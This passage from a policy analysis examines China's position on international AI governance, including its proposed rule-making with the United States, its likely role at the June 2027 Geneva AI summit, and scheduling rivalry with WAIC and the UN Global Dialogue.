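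Chinese officials have not settled how a deal with the United States would fit with their insistence that every country have a voice. On 23 October Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Other governments might reasonably ask how this differs from the exclusive groups that Beijing has criticised since 2023. Wang could answer that the two countries would propose rules and the United Nations would decide on them.

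The Americans are unlikely to test that answer soon. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). Xi called on the United States and China to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). These positions leave room for an incident channel between the two governments, but little room for common rules that other countries could join.

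### China and the Geneva summit

China's stance towards the Geneva summit in June 2027 is unclear, but it will probably attend. It has accepted every previous invitation to the series, and Switzerland is an easier host for it than most because the country belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU, and Geneva hosted both China's 2024 talks with the United States and the first UN Global Dialogue.

How much China will contribute in Geneva is harder to predict. In September, Guo mentioned the United Nations and the talks with Washington as ways to govern AI, but not the summits, which is a faint sign that the summits are not China's first concern. However, he was answering a question about the talks with Washington, so the omission may mean nothing.

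Timing may matter more. WAIC has met in July for the past three years. If it does so again in 2027, it will open weeks after the Geneva summit, whereas five months separated New Delhi from Shanghai in 2026. China will then be preparing its own announcements, perhaps including the start of WAICO's work, while the Swiss want governments to bring something new. The UN's second Global Dialogue is also due in 2027, in New York, and small foreign ministries may be unable to prepare properly for all three.

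The Swiss could reduce that rivalry by treating the Shanghai meeting as a place to follow up on Geneva, as France did with the 2025 WAIC in the Paris Statement. China would probably also welcome a mention of WAICO. But the United States did not endorse the Paris text and has since become more hostile to international bodies for AI, so wording that pleased China could lead it to withhold its endorsement from the Swiss text.
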